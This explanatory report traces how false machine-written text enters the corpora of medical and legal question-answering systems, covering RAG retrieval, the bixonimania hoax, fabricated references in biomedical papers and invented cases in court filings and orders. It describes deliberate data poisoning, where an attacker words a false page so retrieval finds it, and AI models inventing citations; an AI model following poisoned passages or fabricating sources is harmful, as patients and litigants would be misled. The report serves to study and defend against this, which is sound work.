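# False machine-written text in the sources of medical and legal question answering

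## How question-answering systems get their facts, and how false text can reach an answer

A medical or legal question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer, usually with references. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Some hospitals and law firms buy specialised systems, and many other people ask a general chatbot the same questions. All of these systems depend on existing documents, such as journal articles, drug leaflets, statutes, judgments, web pages and patient notes. Language models now write some of those documents. Synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote wholly or largely, may be accurate. But some of it is false, and a false statement can pass from a document into an answer that a patient or litigant relies on.

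### Training and retrieval

Facts get into an answer by two routes, training and retrieval. Both start from a corpus, the collection of documents that developers train a system on or that the system searches. In training, a developer runs the model over the corpus and adjusts its internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions improve. The finished model contains no list of facts and no note of which page supplied them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe this knowledge as frozen once training ends, and possibly incomplete, incorrect or out of date. If the corpus held a false page, its content may surface in answers long afterwards with nothing to connect the two, and nobody can simply delete it. (Models trained again and again on the output of earlier models also lose variety and accuracy, an effect that researchers call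 model collapse.)

Retrieval means looking up text when a question is asked. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and the name is usually shortened to RAG. They joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. They called the model's parameters the system's parametric memory and the searchable index its non-parametric memory. An operator can edit or replace the index without retraining the model, which is useful when the law changes. A false page can affect answers from the day it enters the index, but once it is removed it can no longer reach them through retrieval.

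A model that uses RAG may still answer from what it learned in training, even when it has retrieved the right passage. Tang and colleagues therefore warn that an accurate citation does not prove that the cited passage produced the answer. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to remove or contradict the passage and see whether the answer changes.

### One query from question to answer

An example of a medical question is how often an adult with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate tablets. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, states in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) that patients should take them once a week and never daily, because an overdose can kill. A legal example is how long a party has to appeal a civil judgment of a US federal trial court. Under Rule 4 in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), the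 ordinary limit is 30 days after entry of the judgment, or 60 if the United States, one of its agencies or, in certain suits, one of its officers is a party.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages short enough to search and to fit into a model's input. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), for instance, split a criminal law manual from the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages. The system then usually computes a vector for each passage, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

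When a question arrives, the retriever searches the index. A keyword retriever scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, so "methotrexate" counts far more than "take". A dense retriever compares vectors instead, and can match a passage on "MTX dosing in RA" that shares no words with the question. Many systems run both and merge the results. The pipeline in *Legal-DC* (2026), built for legal consultation questions, keeps the best 20 passages from a combined keyword and vector search, then narrows them with a second search.

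A ranker puts the surviving passages in order. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a common type, the cross-encoder, which scores the question and a passage as a pair. This is slower but more precise than comparing vectors computed in advance. The top few passages go into the prompt, the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the evidence. The model that writes the answer is called the reader. If all goes well, its answer is "once a week", with a link to the MHRA's page, or "30 days, or 60 if the United States is a party", with a reference to Rule 4. In some systems, the model then checks its own draft.

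In newer "agentic" systems, the order of these steps is not fixed. The model's output determines whether to search, which words to search for, and when to stop. A single question may trigger many searches, which gives both false pages and the true pages that contradict them more chances to turn up.

The keyword score and the vector comparison both measure how closely a page resembles the question, not whether it is true. A page that wrongly recommends methotrexate every day for rheumatoid arthritis uses nearly the same words as the MHRA's page and will have a similar vector. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a RAG answer as "only as trustworthy as the text that reaches the prompt". A designer can add a preference for trusted publishers or restrict the corpus to them. Otherwise, catching false text is left to the reader model, which is instructed to treat the passages as true.

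The original mathematics of RAG shows how one passage can move an answer. Lewis and colleagues, and later Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as a sum over the retrieved documents *d*:

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

The probability of an answer y to a question x is the sum, over the retrieved documents d, of P(d | x) × P(y | x, d). P(d | x) is the weight the retriever gives to a document, and P(y | x, d) is the probability of the answer given that document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false page has a quarter of the total weight, and that the model answers "daily" eight times in ten when given that page and never when given the others. The chance of "daily" is then 0.25 × 0.8, or one in five. Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt, where they interact,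 so the sum no longer holds exactly, but the answer still depends on both retrieval and reading.

### Who wrote a text, and whether it is true

People and machines can each write true or false text, and even an official document written by a person can be wrong. In 2004 a federal trial judge reopened the time for a prisoner, Keith Bowles, to appeal. The judge's order gave him 17 days, but the law allowed only 14. Bowles filed within the 17 days but after the 14. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the appeals court had no power to hear his appeal (FindLaw, *Keith Bowles, Petitioner v. Harry Russell, Warden*, 2007).

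| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The MHRA's page on weekly methotrexate | The order giving Bowles 17 days |
| Synthetic | A model-written leaflet that gives the weekly schedule | A model-written leaflet that gives a daily schedule for arthritis |

Contamination is the presence of false synthetic text in a corpus. Software that detects machine writing estimates only whether a machine wrote a document, not whether the document is accurate. Even a perfect count of synthetic pages would therefore give only an upper limit on contamination.

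False synthetic text gets into a corpus by accident or by design. A hallucination is a statement a model produces that is false or that its sources do not support, and anyone who publishes a model's draft without checking it may contaminate a corpus unintentionally. Data poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change what a model says. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) simulated both with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. For the accidental case, the researchers asked the model for a background document answering a question and kept any errors it made. For one of the deliberate cases, they supplied a false answer and asked for a document supporting it. A retriever may treat the two documents alike, but they do not arise equally often or in the same places. Accidental errors occur wherever the model is weak, while an attacker chooses the question and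 can word the page so that a search finds it.

A system can also give a wrong answer when everything in its corpus is true. Some cancer treatments require methotrexate every day, and a reader that applies the schedule from an accurate page on cancer to arthritis gives a dangerous answer with a genuine citation. Similarly, a reader could apply the 60-day limit for cases involving the United States to a dispute between two companies.

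Butler and Butler sort such failures into three types. In a hallucination, the answer contains facts absent from the retrieved passages. In a retrieval error, the system missed the right passage and answered faithfully from the wrong ones. In a reasoning error, the system found the right passage, but its answer is wrong even though the sources support it. This scheme assumes that the corpus is accurate. An answer that faithfully repeated a false page would count as supported by its sources, so it would be classed as a retrieval or reasoning error. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers need to compare the results with those from a clean corpus.

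### The chain from false document to harm

For a false document to do damage through retrieval, the corpus has to contain one that bears on the question, the retriever has to find it, the reader has to follow it, and everyone who sees the answer has to miss the mistake. The chance of all this is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(uncaught false answer) = P(in corpus) × P(retrieved) × P(followed) × P(not caught)

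As an invented example, suppose that 2% of questions have a false document in the corpus, the retriever finds it half the time, the reader follows it in 30% of those cases, and 80% of the resulting errors go unnoticed. Then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0024, so 2.4 answers in 1,000 would contain an unnoticed error from a false document.

Published figures often cover only part of this chain. Researchers who plant a false document for every question set the first factor to 1. If they place it directly in the prompt, they also set the second to 1, and if they score the raw output, no one has had a chance to catch errors. Tested this way, the same imaginary system would show a failure rate of 30%. Both figures would be correct, but taking 30% as the everyday risk would overstate that risk by a factor of 125.

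Multiplying averages taken over all questions would be just as wrong, because the factors tend to rise together. A rare topic has few good pages, so a false one is more likely to be retrieved. Suppose the last two factors stay the same, but 90% of questions are common, with a 1% chance of a false document and a 45% chance of retrieval, while the other 10% are rare, with chances of 11% and 95%. The averages are still 2% and 50%, but the true total is now about 3.5 in 1,000, and rare questions account for nearly three quarters of it.

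The last factor depends on how plausible the error looks. In his dissent in the Bowles case, Justice Souter observed that a mistake of a few days was probably too small to make either side's lawyer check the rules, but that a wrong year would have been different. A model's errors often look plausible.

When false text reaches a model through training, the steps are different because no search takes place. The training corpus must contain the false statement, and the model must learn it.

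### Attributable error and propagation rate

A question-answering system makes some mistakes even with a clean corpus. The attributable error of a contaminated corpus is therefore the system's error rate with that corpus minus its error rate with a clean one. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* makes this kind of comparison by running the same systems on the same questions with and without the false documents.

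Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, define the propagation rate for patient records as the share of all cases in which a particular error added to a record reaches a model's summary. They add an unsupported possible diagnosis to a record and have a model summarise both the altered record and a matched control. They count a case only if the diagnosis appears in the summary of the altered record and not in the summary of the control.

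The propagation rate and the attributable error can differ on the same data. For example, a system might answer 100 questions, each with a false dose planted in the contaminated corpus. With the clean corpus, it gets 8 wrong and gives the false dose in 2 of those. With the contaminated corpus, it gives the false dose in the same 2 and in 7 more, so the propagation rate is 7%. But the system had already got 2 of those 7 wrong in some other way, so total errors rise from 8 to 13, and the attributable error is 5 percentage points. A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a careful study repeats the clean run to see how often the false statement appears without the planted text.

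### Why medicine and law are exposed

Lewis and colleagues call a task knowledge-intensive if people could not reasonably do it without an outside source, and much of medicine and law fits that description. Answers in both fields rest on cited authority. Butler and Butler argue that in legal work, being able to verify a conclusion often matters at least as much as whether it is true. A false document can be cited like any other source, so a careful user who asks for a source discovers the problem only by checking the document against something else.

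Often the corpus contains few other pages against which to check a false one. Leaflets, formularies and textbooks all give weekly dosing for methotrexate, so one false page on that subject is far outnumbered. But for the dose of a seldom-used drug in a newborn, or a filing rule specific to one local court, the corpus may contain only two relevant pages, and a single false one would then be half the evidence.

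A single wrong detail can also decide the outcome. The MHRA knew of 11 UK reports of serious toxicity between 2006 and July 2020 in which patients had mistakenly taken methotrexate daily instead of weekly, and some overdoses were fatal. Swissmedic's *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors* describes a man whose hospital records showed a prescription for 20 mg once a day instead of once a week; he recovered after treatment. Bowles's appeal ended because his notice of appeal reached the court two days after the lawful deadline.

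## Machine-written errors in medical literature and on the web

Both journal articles and web pages contain false text, and some of it was put there on purpose. In 2024 a researcher in Sweden made up an eye disease, bixonimania, and posted about it online to see what chatbots would do. Within weeks they were describing the disease to users as real.

### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students where language models get their data. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalled that few of them knew, and said she wanted an example they could trace through the whole system. She invented a condition called "bixonimania", which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The word was new, so any chatbot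 that used it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from her pages.

She reasoned that universities and named researchers count as credible sources, so she invented both. She also mentioned the disease in posts on Medium, a blogging site, in March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, came next. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went up on 26 April under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It reported a program that recognised the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes.

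A careful reader of either preprint would have noticed something wrong. The results section of the first contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes a trial that recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit their funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Other signs are less obvious. The "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. The skin types have letters such as Q and Z, whereas the real Fitzpatrick scale has six numbered types. The reference lists include papers on bixonimania from 2022 and 2023, before the word existed.

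Neither abstract, however, contains the admission that the disease is fictional. A search that returns short passages could retrieve the first preprint's abstract, with its claim that the disease affects 1 person in 90,000, without that admission.

Neither preprint states whether a person or a model wrote it. The first cites a Medium account called "gptmanuscript", which suggests but does not prove that a model helped write the preprint. Bixonimania is therefore a clear case of false text planted on purpose, but it may not be a case of machine-written text.

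By April 2024, chatbots were using the name of the invented disease bixonimania in their answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in the journal Nature, reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" that month. Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström entered symptoms alone, conjunctivitis and allergies came up first. Bixonimania appeared only after she had ruled out the likelier causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

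The dates suggest that very little text was needed. The second preprint appeared too late to influence the April answers, and the first was public for only the last five days of that month, so the blog posts may have been enough. The speed also suggests live search rather than training. Osmanovic Thunström mentions live web access but puts more weight on training through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use as training text.

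On 27 November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). The patients with the darkest circles spent the most hours at screens. In discussing this finding, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the preprints. The sentence is serious in tone, appears among findings from real patients, and has none of the jokes that showed the original was fake. A corpus restricted to peer-reviewed journals would have excluded the blog posts and preprints but included this article.

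Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gave no before-and-after figures in the interview.

Nature contacted Cureus while preparing its report, and the journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the reason given in the retraction notice: "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Nature published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the other preprint.

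The experiment shows that a false claim can get from a blog post into chatbots' answers, and from a preprint into a journal. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American give examples of bad answers but not the number of questions asked, so there is no way to calculate how often this happens. An invented word is also an easy case, because no accurate page about bixonimania existed in 2024 and a search for it could find only Osmanovic Thunström's pages and others that relied on them. A false page about methotrexate would have to compete with many correct ones.

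*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Menz and colleagues used a public language model to write 102 disinformation articles on vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. People may never read such articles, though, and the reviewers found little evidence linking AI-generated health misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm.

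### Invented references in medical papers

Accidental errors are harder to trace, because nobody labels them. One kind is fairly easy to count: references to papers that do not exist. An author asks a model for a draft or for a supporting citation, the model produces a plausible title, and the author submits it without looking it up. (Lawyers have filed invented court cases in much the same way.)

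Several teams have measured how often models fabricate citations. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, set a harder task. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it in full, without web search. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) checked the citations in models' answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra.

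| Model | Task | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Literature reviews (Linardon and colleagues) | 35 of 176 (20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Missing reference (Topaz and colleagues) | 10.2% of responses; declined 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Same | 33.6% |
| Ministral 3B | Same | 98.4% |
| All 26 models | Same | 55.4% |
| OpenEvidence | Surgery questions (*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*) | 0 of 47 |
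| ChatGPT-4o | Same | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | Same | 13 of 39 (33%) |

Topaz and colleagues ran their tests in April and July on models released between March 2023 and May 2026, including some very small ones, so these rates don't describe the strongest models of December 2026. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of references were invented.

The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a model writing a review can cite the papers it knows best, while one filling a particular gap may not know a suitable paper. It can avoid inventing a reference by refusing, as Claude Opus 4.8 did about half the time, or by staying vague. In the surgery study, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented no references, but 34 of its 40 citations were general mentions of guidelines that a reader could not look up. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, did well, but only on a single topic, and 47 citations are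 too few to establish that its error rate is zero.

The rate of missing papers also depends on how they are counted. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), which tested five models on orthodontic questions, reported a rate of 74.2%. It would have been 89.8% if the researchers had also counted citations for which the database query failed.

Many references to real papers still contain errors. When the models in Topaz and colleagues' study named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually right and the rest were made up. Other references combined a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, an error that checking whether the identifier exists would miss. For example, the identifier given for a cardiovascular study led to one on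 orthodontics.

Fifty of the 69 passages contained an invented reference when they were first published. Topaz and colleagues used these 50 to test whether models would repeat the invented reference. The models almost never did, with matching identifiers in only 0.1% of cases. When a model made up a reference, it generally made up a new one, so these errors were mostly the models' own rather than copies of contaminated training text. Because the models had no search tool, the result does not cover a system that retrieves the published paper containing the fake reference.

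Topaz and other colleagues had already measured how many invented references get into print, in an audit that The Lancet published in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 4,046 of these were probably fake, about one in 24,000. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that the probable fakes appeared in 2,810 papers. One paper, on urinary surgery, had 18 fakes among its 30 references.

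The share of PubMed-indexed papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share as 1 in 2,828 for 2023, 1 in 458 for 2025 and 1 in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

The true figures are probably higher. The auditors did not count invented references without a PubMed identifier, and nearly a quarter of all references lacked one. Practical Neurology notes that the auditors estimated how many of the flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. Eye on Optics mentions an analysis by Nature suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. The audit's narrow scope would explain at least part of the gap between the two estimates.

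The auditors also could not tell who or what had invented the references. They named careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated research) as possible causes. The timing points to language models, since the rise was steepest from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) adds the hypothesis that people seldom invent whole citations without AI. But the audit begins in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it has no baseline from before chatbots were in wide use.

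For question answering, a fake reference matters less than the sentence that cites it. That sentence may well be true, since the fake reference shows only that nobody checked this part of the paper. But the reference also makes a doubtful claim look supported. If a retriever selects the passage, the reader model receives a claim with a citation, just as it would for a sound claim. An audit of reference lists cannot show how many of these claims are false.

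### How much of the web is synthetic

In a widely quoted estimate, Paredes and colleagues (2026) at Graphite, a search-marketing firm, concluded that as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones are now being published online. Their colleagues Druck and Smith (2026) report in *RAG Collapse* that a substantial share of the pages that language models cite is also AI-generated. In January 2026, they collected pages cited by ChatGPT and by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They collected pages cited by ChatGPT again in June.

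Both findings depend on GPTZero, which, like all detectors of machine writing, makes mistakes. Druck and Smith count a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labels it "AI" or "mixed", so the total includes pages that people partly wrote. Their firm also has a commercial interest, because its clients want to appear in chatbots' answers. The even split is among newly published articles and may not hold for search results, which include many older pages.

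The figures are weak evidence about health pages. Most of Druck and Smith's 1,019 questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The set excluded factual questions with one correct answer, such as a patient's question about a dose. The synthetic share of cited health pages could be higher if publishers of cheap content favour health topics, or lower if search engines favour hospitals and government agencies.

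Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), whom Topaz and colleagues cite, estimated that by the end of 2025, 89% of new biomedical papers had signs of model-assisted writing. This category is much broader than synthetic text, because an author who asked a model only to correct the grammar may leave the same signs as one who had it write the whole paper.

The estimate puts the share of papers that show signs of a model's help at about 89 in 100, while the Lancet audit detected an invented reference in roughly one paper in 277. Signs of a model's help are therefore nearly 250 times as common as detected invented references. The real gap between machine involvement and falsehood must be smaller, because invented references are only one kind of error.

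### What remains after a retraction

A retraction changes an article's status at the journal but does not change copies held elsewhere. Cureus published its retraction notice as a separate document with its own identifier, so a company that had downloaded the article in 2025 would still have the bixonimania sentence in its index unless it fetched the notice and matched it to the article. The preprints' licence lets anyone copy and redistribute them, and the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages, kept a copy of the first preprint. The retraction also would not change a model that had already learned the word in training.

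Chatbots' answers were inconsistent even while the correction was under way. Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it described the disease as real. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has stopped repeating a false claim.

After Nature's report, several chatbots began to answer correctly. Deleting the preprints may have helped, but the publicity must have helped too. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and magazines have explained the hoax, so a search for the word now returns accurate pages, while in 2024 it returned only false ones. An ordinary error in an obscure paper gets no such attention. If the journal retracts that paper, the false sentence may disappear from the journal's site without any page appearing elsewhere to contradict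 it.

When a reference is invented, there is no paper to retract, so someone has to correct each article that cites it. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and his co-authors recommend that journals check references automatically when a paper is submitted, screen articles they have already published, and add information about a paper's integrity to its record. The integrity information would be the most useful of these to the operator of a question-answering system, whose software could read the warning along with the article.

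## Invented cases in court records and legal databases

An invented court decision got into the two main US legal databases because a judge attached it to his opinion as a warning. ChatGPT had made up *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2018 ruling of a federal appeals court. Lawyers in a suit against the airline Avianca cited it in a brief, and when the court asked for a copy, they filed text that ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge Castel, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, sanctioned them in *Mata v. Avianca*. He included the fake ruling as an appendix to his opinion and stamped it "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY".

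### How Westlaw and Lexis handle invented cases

American lawyers usually read judgments in Westlaw or Lexis, subscription databases that collect court opinions and turn their citations into links. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian describes watching both databases on the night of the *Mata* ruling. Both at first included the full text of the fake Varghese decision, despite the judge's stamp, and turned its citations to other fake cases into links. Within a few days, both publishers had replaced the text with an image of the decision and added disclaimers. People can still read the decision, but software that copies or searches text will skip it unless the software also reads images.

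When a decision mentions invented cases, both publishers now leave the court's words alone, put a warning at the top and remove any link from the suspect citation. These decisions usually reprimand whoever filed the citation. Westlaw's warning appears within a day or two and describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel". In June 2026, Lexis was adding a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark to its warning. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it, such as an invented case or an invented quotation from a real one.

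Lexis and Westlaw have both occasionally linked citations of invented cases to real, unrelated ones. A US case citation consists of a name and a number, such as 995 F.2d 348, which means page 348 of volume 995 in a series of printed reports. A model may attach an invented name to a genuine number, and the link then leads to the real case at that number. A reader in a hurry may see a genuine judgment and check no further. Lexis designed its new system to prevent this, and the UNC librarian expected Westlaw to do something similar.

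A warning at the top of a page works for a person who reads from the top. But a RAG system splits the decision into passages, so the warning and the fake citation may end up in different passages unless the software copies the warning to every passage. Publishers add these warnings themselves, so an operator who builds a corpus from the courts' websites gets the same decisions without them.

The UNC librarian counted the marked decisions on 5 June 2026 and compared them with *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris.

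| US decisions, early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked on Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Marked on Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| In Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

At least 92 of the decisions marked on Lexis therefore had no such warning on Westlaw. Charlotin's list is longer than either publisher's, so neither had marked everything on it. The totals do not measure contamination, because in most of these decisions the court names a false citation to reject it, and the surrounding text is accurate.

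### How often models invent cases

Most invented cases first appear in a draft of a legal document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT invents cases in such drafts. They wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found fake citations, and gave them to eight models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so litigants without a lawyer were likely to have used it. The researchers looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

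The GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

Even the lower rate matters in a long document. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each has the same independent chance of being invented. About 22% of such briefs would contain at least one invented case at a rate of 1.23%, and about 74% would at 6.57%. Errors probably cluster in briefs on obscure subjects, which would make the real shares lower but put more invented cases in the worst briefs.

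The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 draft more than 500 times, but the typical case in a GPT-4o draft as few as 105 times. A lawyer is likely to notice something odd about a supposed landmark case but has no reason to recognise an obscure one, whether or not it is real.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson regard their rates as a lower bound, because their test counts a real case as correct even when it does not support the point it is cited for. But their prompts imitate documents that already contained errors, and ordinary drafting may be easier. The test also covers models only up to GPT-5.1, so its rates do not describe the strongest models of December 2026.

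Lawyers and litigants catch some of these errors before filing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own search with Charlotin's data and found more than 1,000 filings that still contained them. Fabricated citations were rare before chatbots, though the researchers mention a 2009 case in Puerto Rico.

Charlotin's worldwide count stood at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a software vendor that checked the database, reported that the count had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American decisions. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, and he reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

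These figures count court decisions, so they miss false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he makes an exception for some rulings in which a judge may have used AI. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more often. Nobody can turn the count into a rate without knowing how many filings drew on a model.

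The evidence that a model was responsible is often indirect. Of 50 entries dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, only four name a tool (ChatGPT in three and Google's AI Overview in one). For most of the others, the database lists the tool as "implied", meaning the court inferred AI use from the kind of mistake. This inference is usually reasonable, since few people would make up a case with a plausible number by hand, but it is weaker evidence than an admission.

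### False text in the courts' own orders

Opposing lawyers have a reason to check the citations in a brief, but later readers have much less reason to check a citation once a judge has adopted it in an order. Judges in some US courts ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign, so a lawyer's citation error can pass directly into the court's order.

In May 2024, a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Shahid had argued that her husband was wrong to give her notice of the divorce only by publication. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Shahid's side pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The lawyer's response brief did not address them, and two of the four cases cited in one part of it also appeared to be fictitious, according to extracts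 in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. Judge Watkins's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) vacated the order on 30 June 2025 and sent the case back for a new hearing. The appeals court also penalised the lawyer. It described the cases as "possibly" AI hallucinations, so AI use is suspected but not established.

A year later the same appeals court dealt with another order of this kind in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, which Berman (2026) describes in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it with the false authority still in it. The appeals court called this "regrettable".

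In two federal cases, the false text came from the judge's staff. In one, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit on 30 June 2025. A defence lawyer later sent him a list of errors in the opinion. According to *Fake Quotes and Factual Errors* (2025), the opinion described motions to dismiss as denied in three cases where the courts had granted them. It also attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July.

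By then Neals's opinion had been public for little more than three weeks, and lawyers had already used it in another case. Shareholders were suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same district. Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) reports that the shareholders' lawyers had sent the opinion to the judge as "supplemental authority", a new ruling that supports arguments already made. Outlook's lawyers had to tell that judge that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies".

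The Neals opinion cited in the Outlook case was a real federal court decision with a real docket number, so checking that it existed would not have revealed its mistakes. A reader had to look up the cases that Neals cited to find them.

When Neals withdrew the opinion, observers could only guess that AI was involved. In an October 2025 letter, Neals admitted that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission (The Star, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025). Neals called the release of the draft "human error".

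The other judge in that report was Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, who on 20 July 2025 temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an appeals court later found that his order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties, and quoted four phrases from the law that are not in its text. The court also found that the order relied on declarations from four people who "may not even exist".

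The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that kept the original date. On 1 August he refused to restore the first version alongside it. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* (2025) quotes Wingate in its title.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision. Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that there seemed to be no case with that name or at that number. The false citation remained after both a review prompted by complaints and a news report that named it.

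Wingate later admitted that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on an early draft. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* (2025) quotes Wingate as saying that the draft "should have never been docketed". That explains how the first order went out, but not how Cousins remained in the second.

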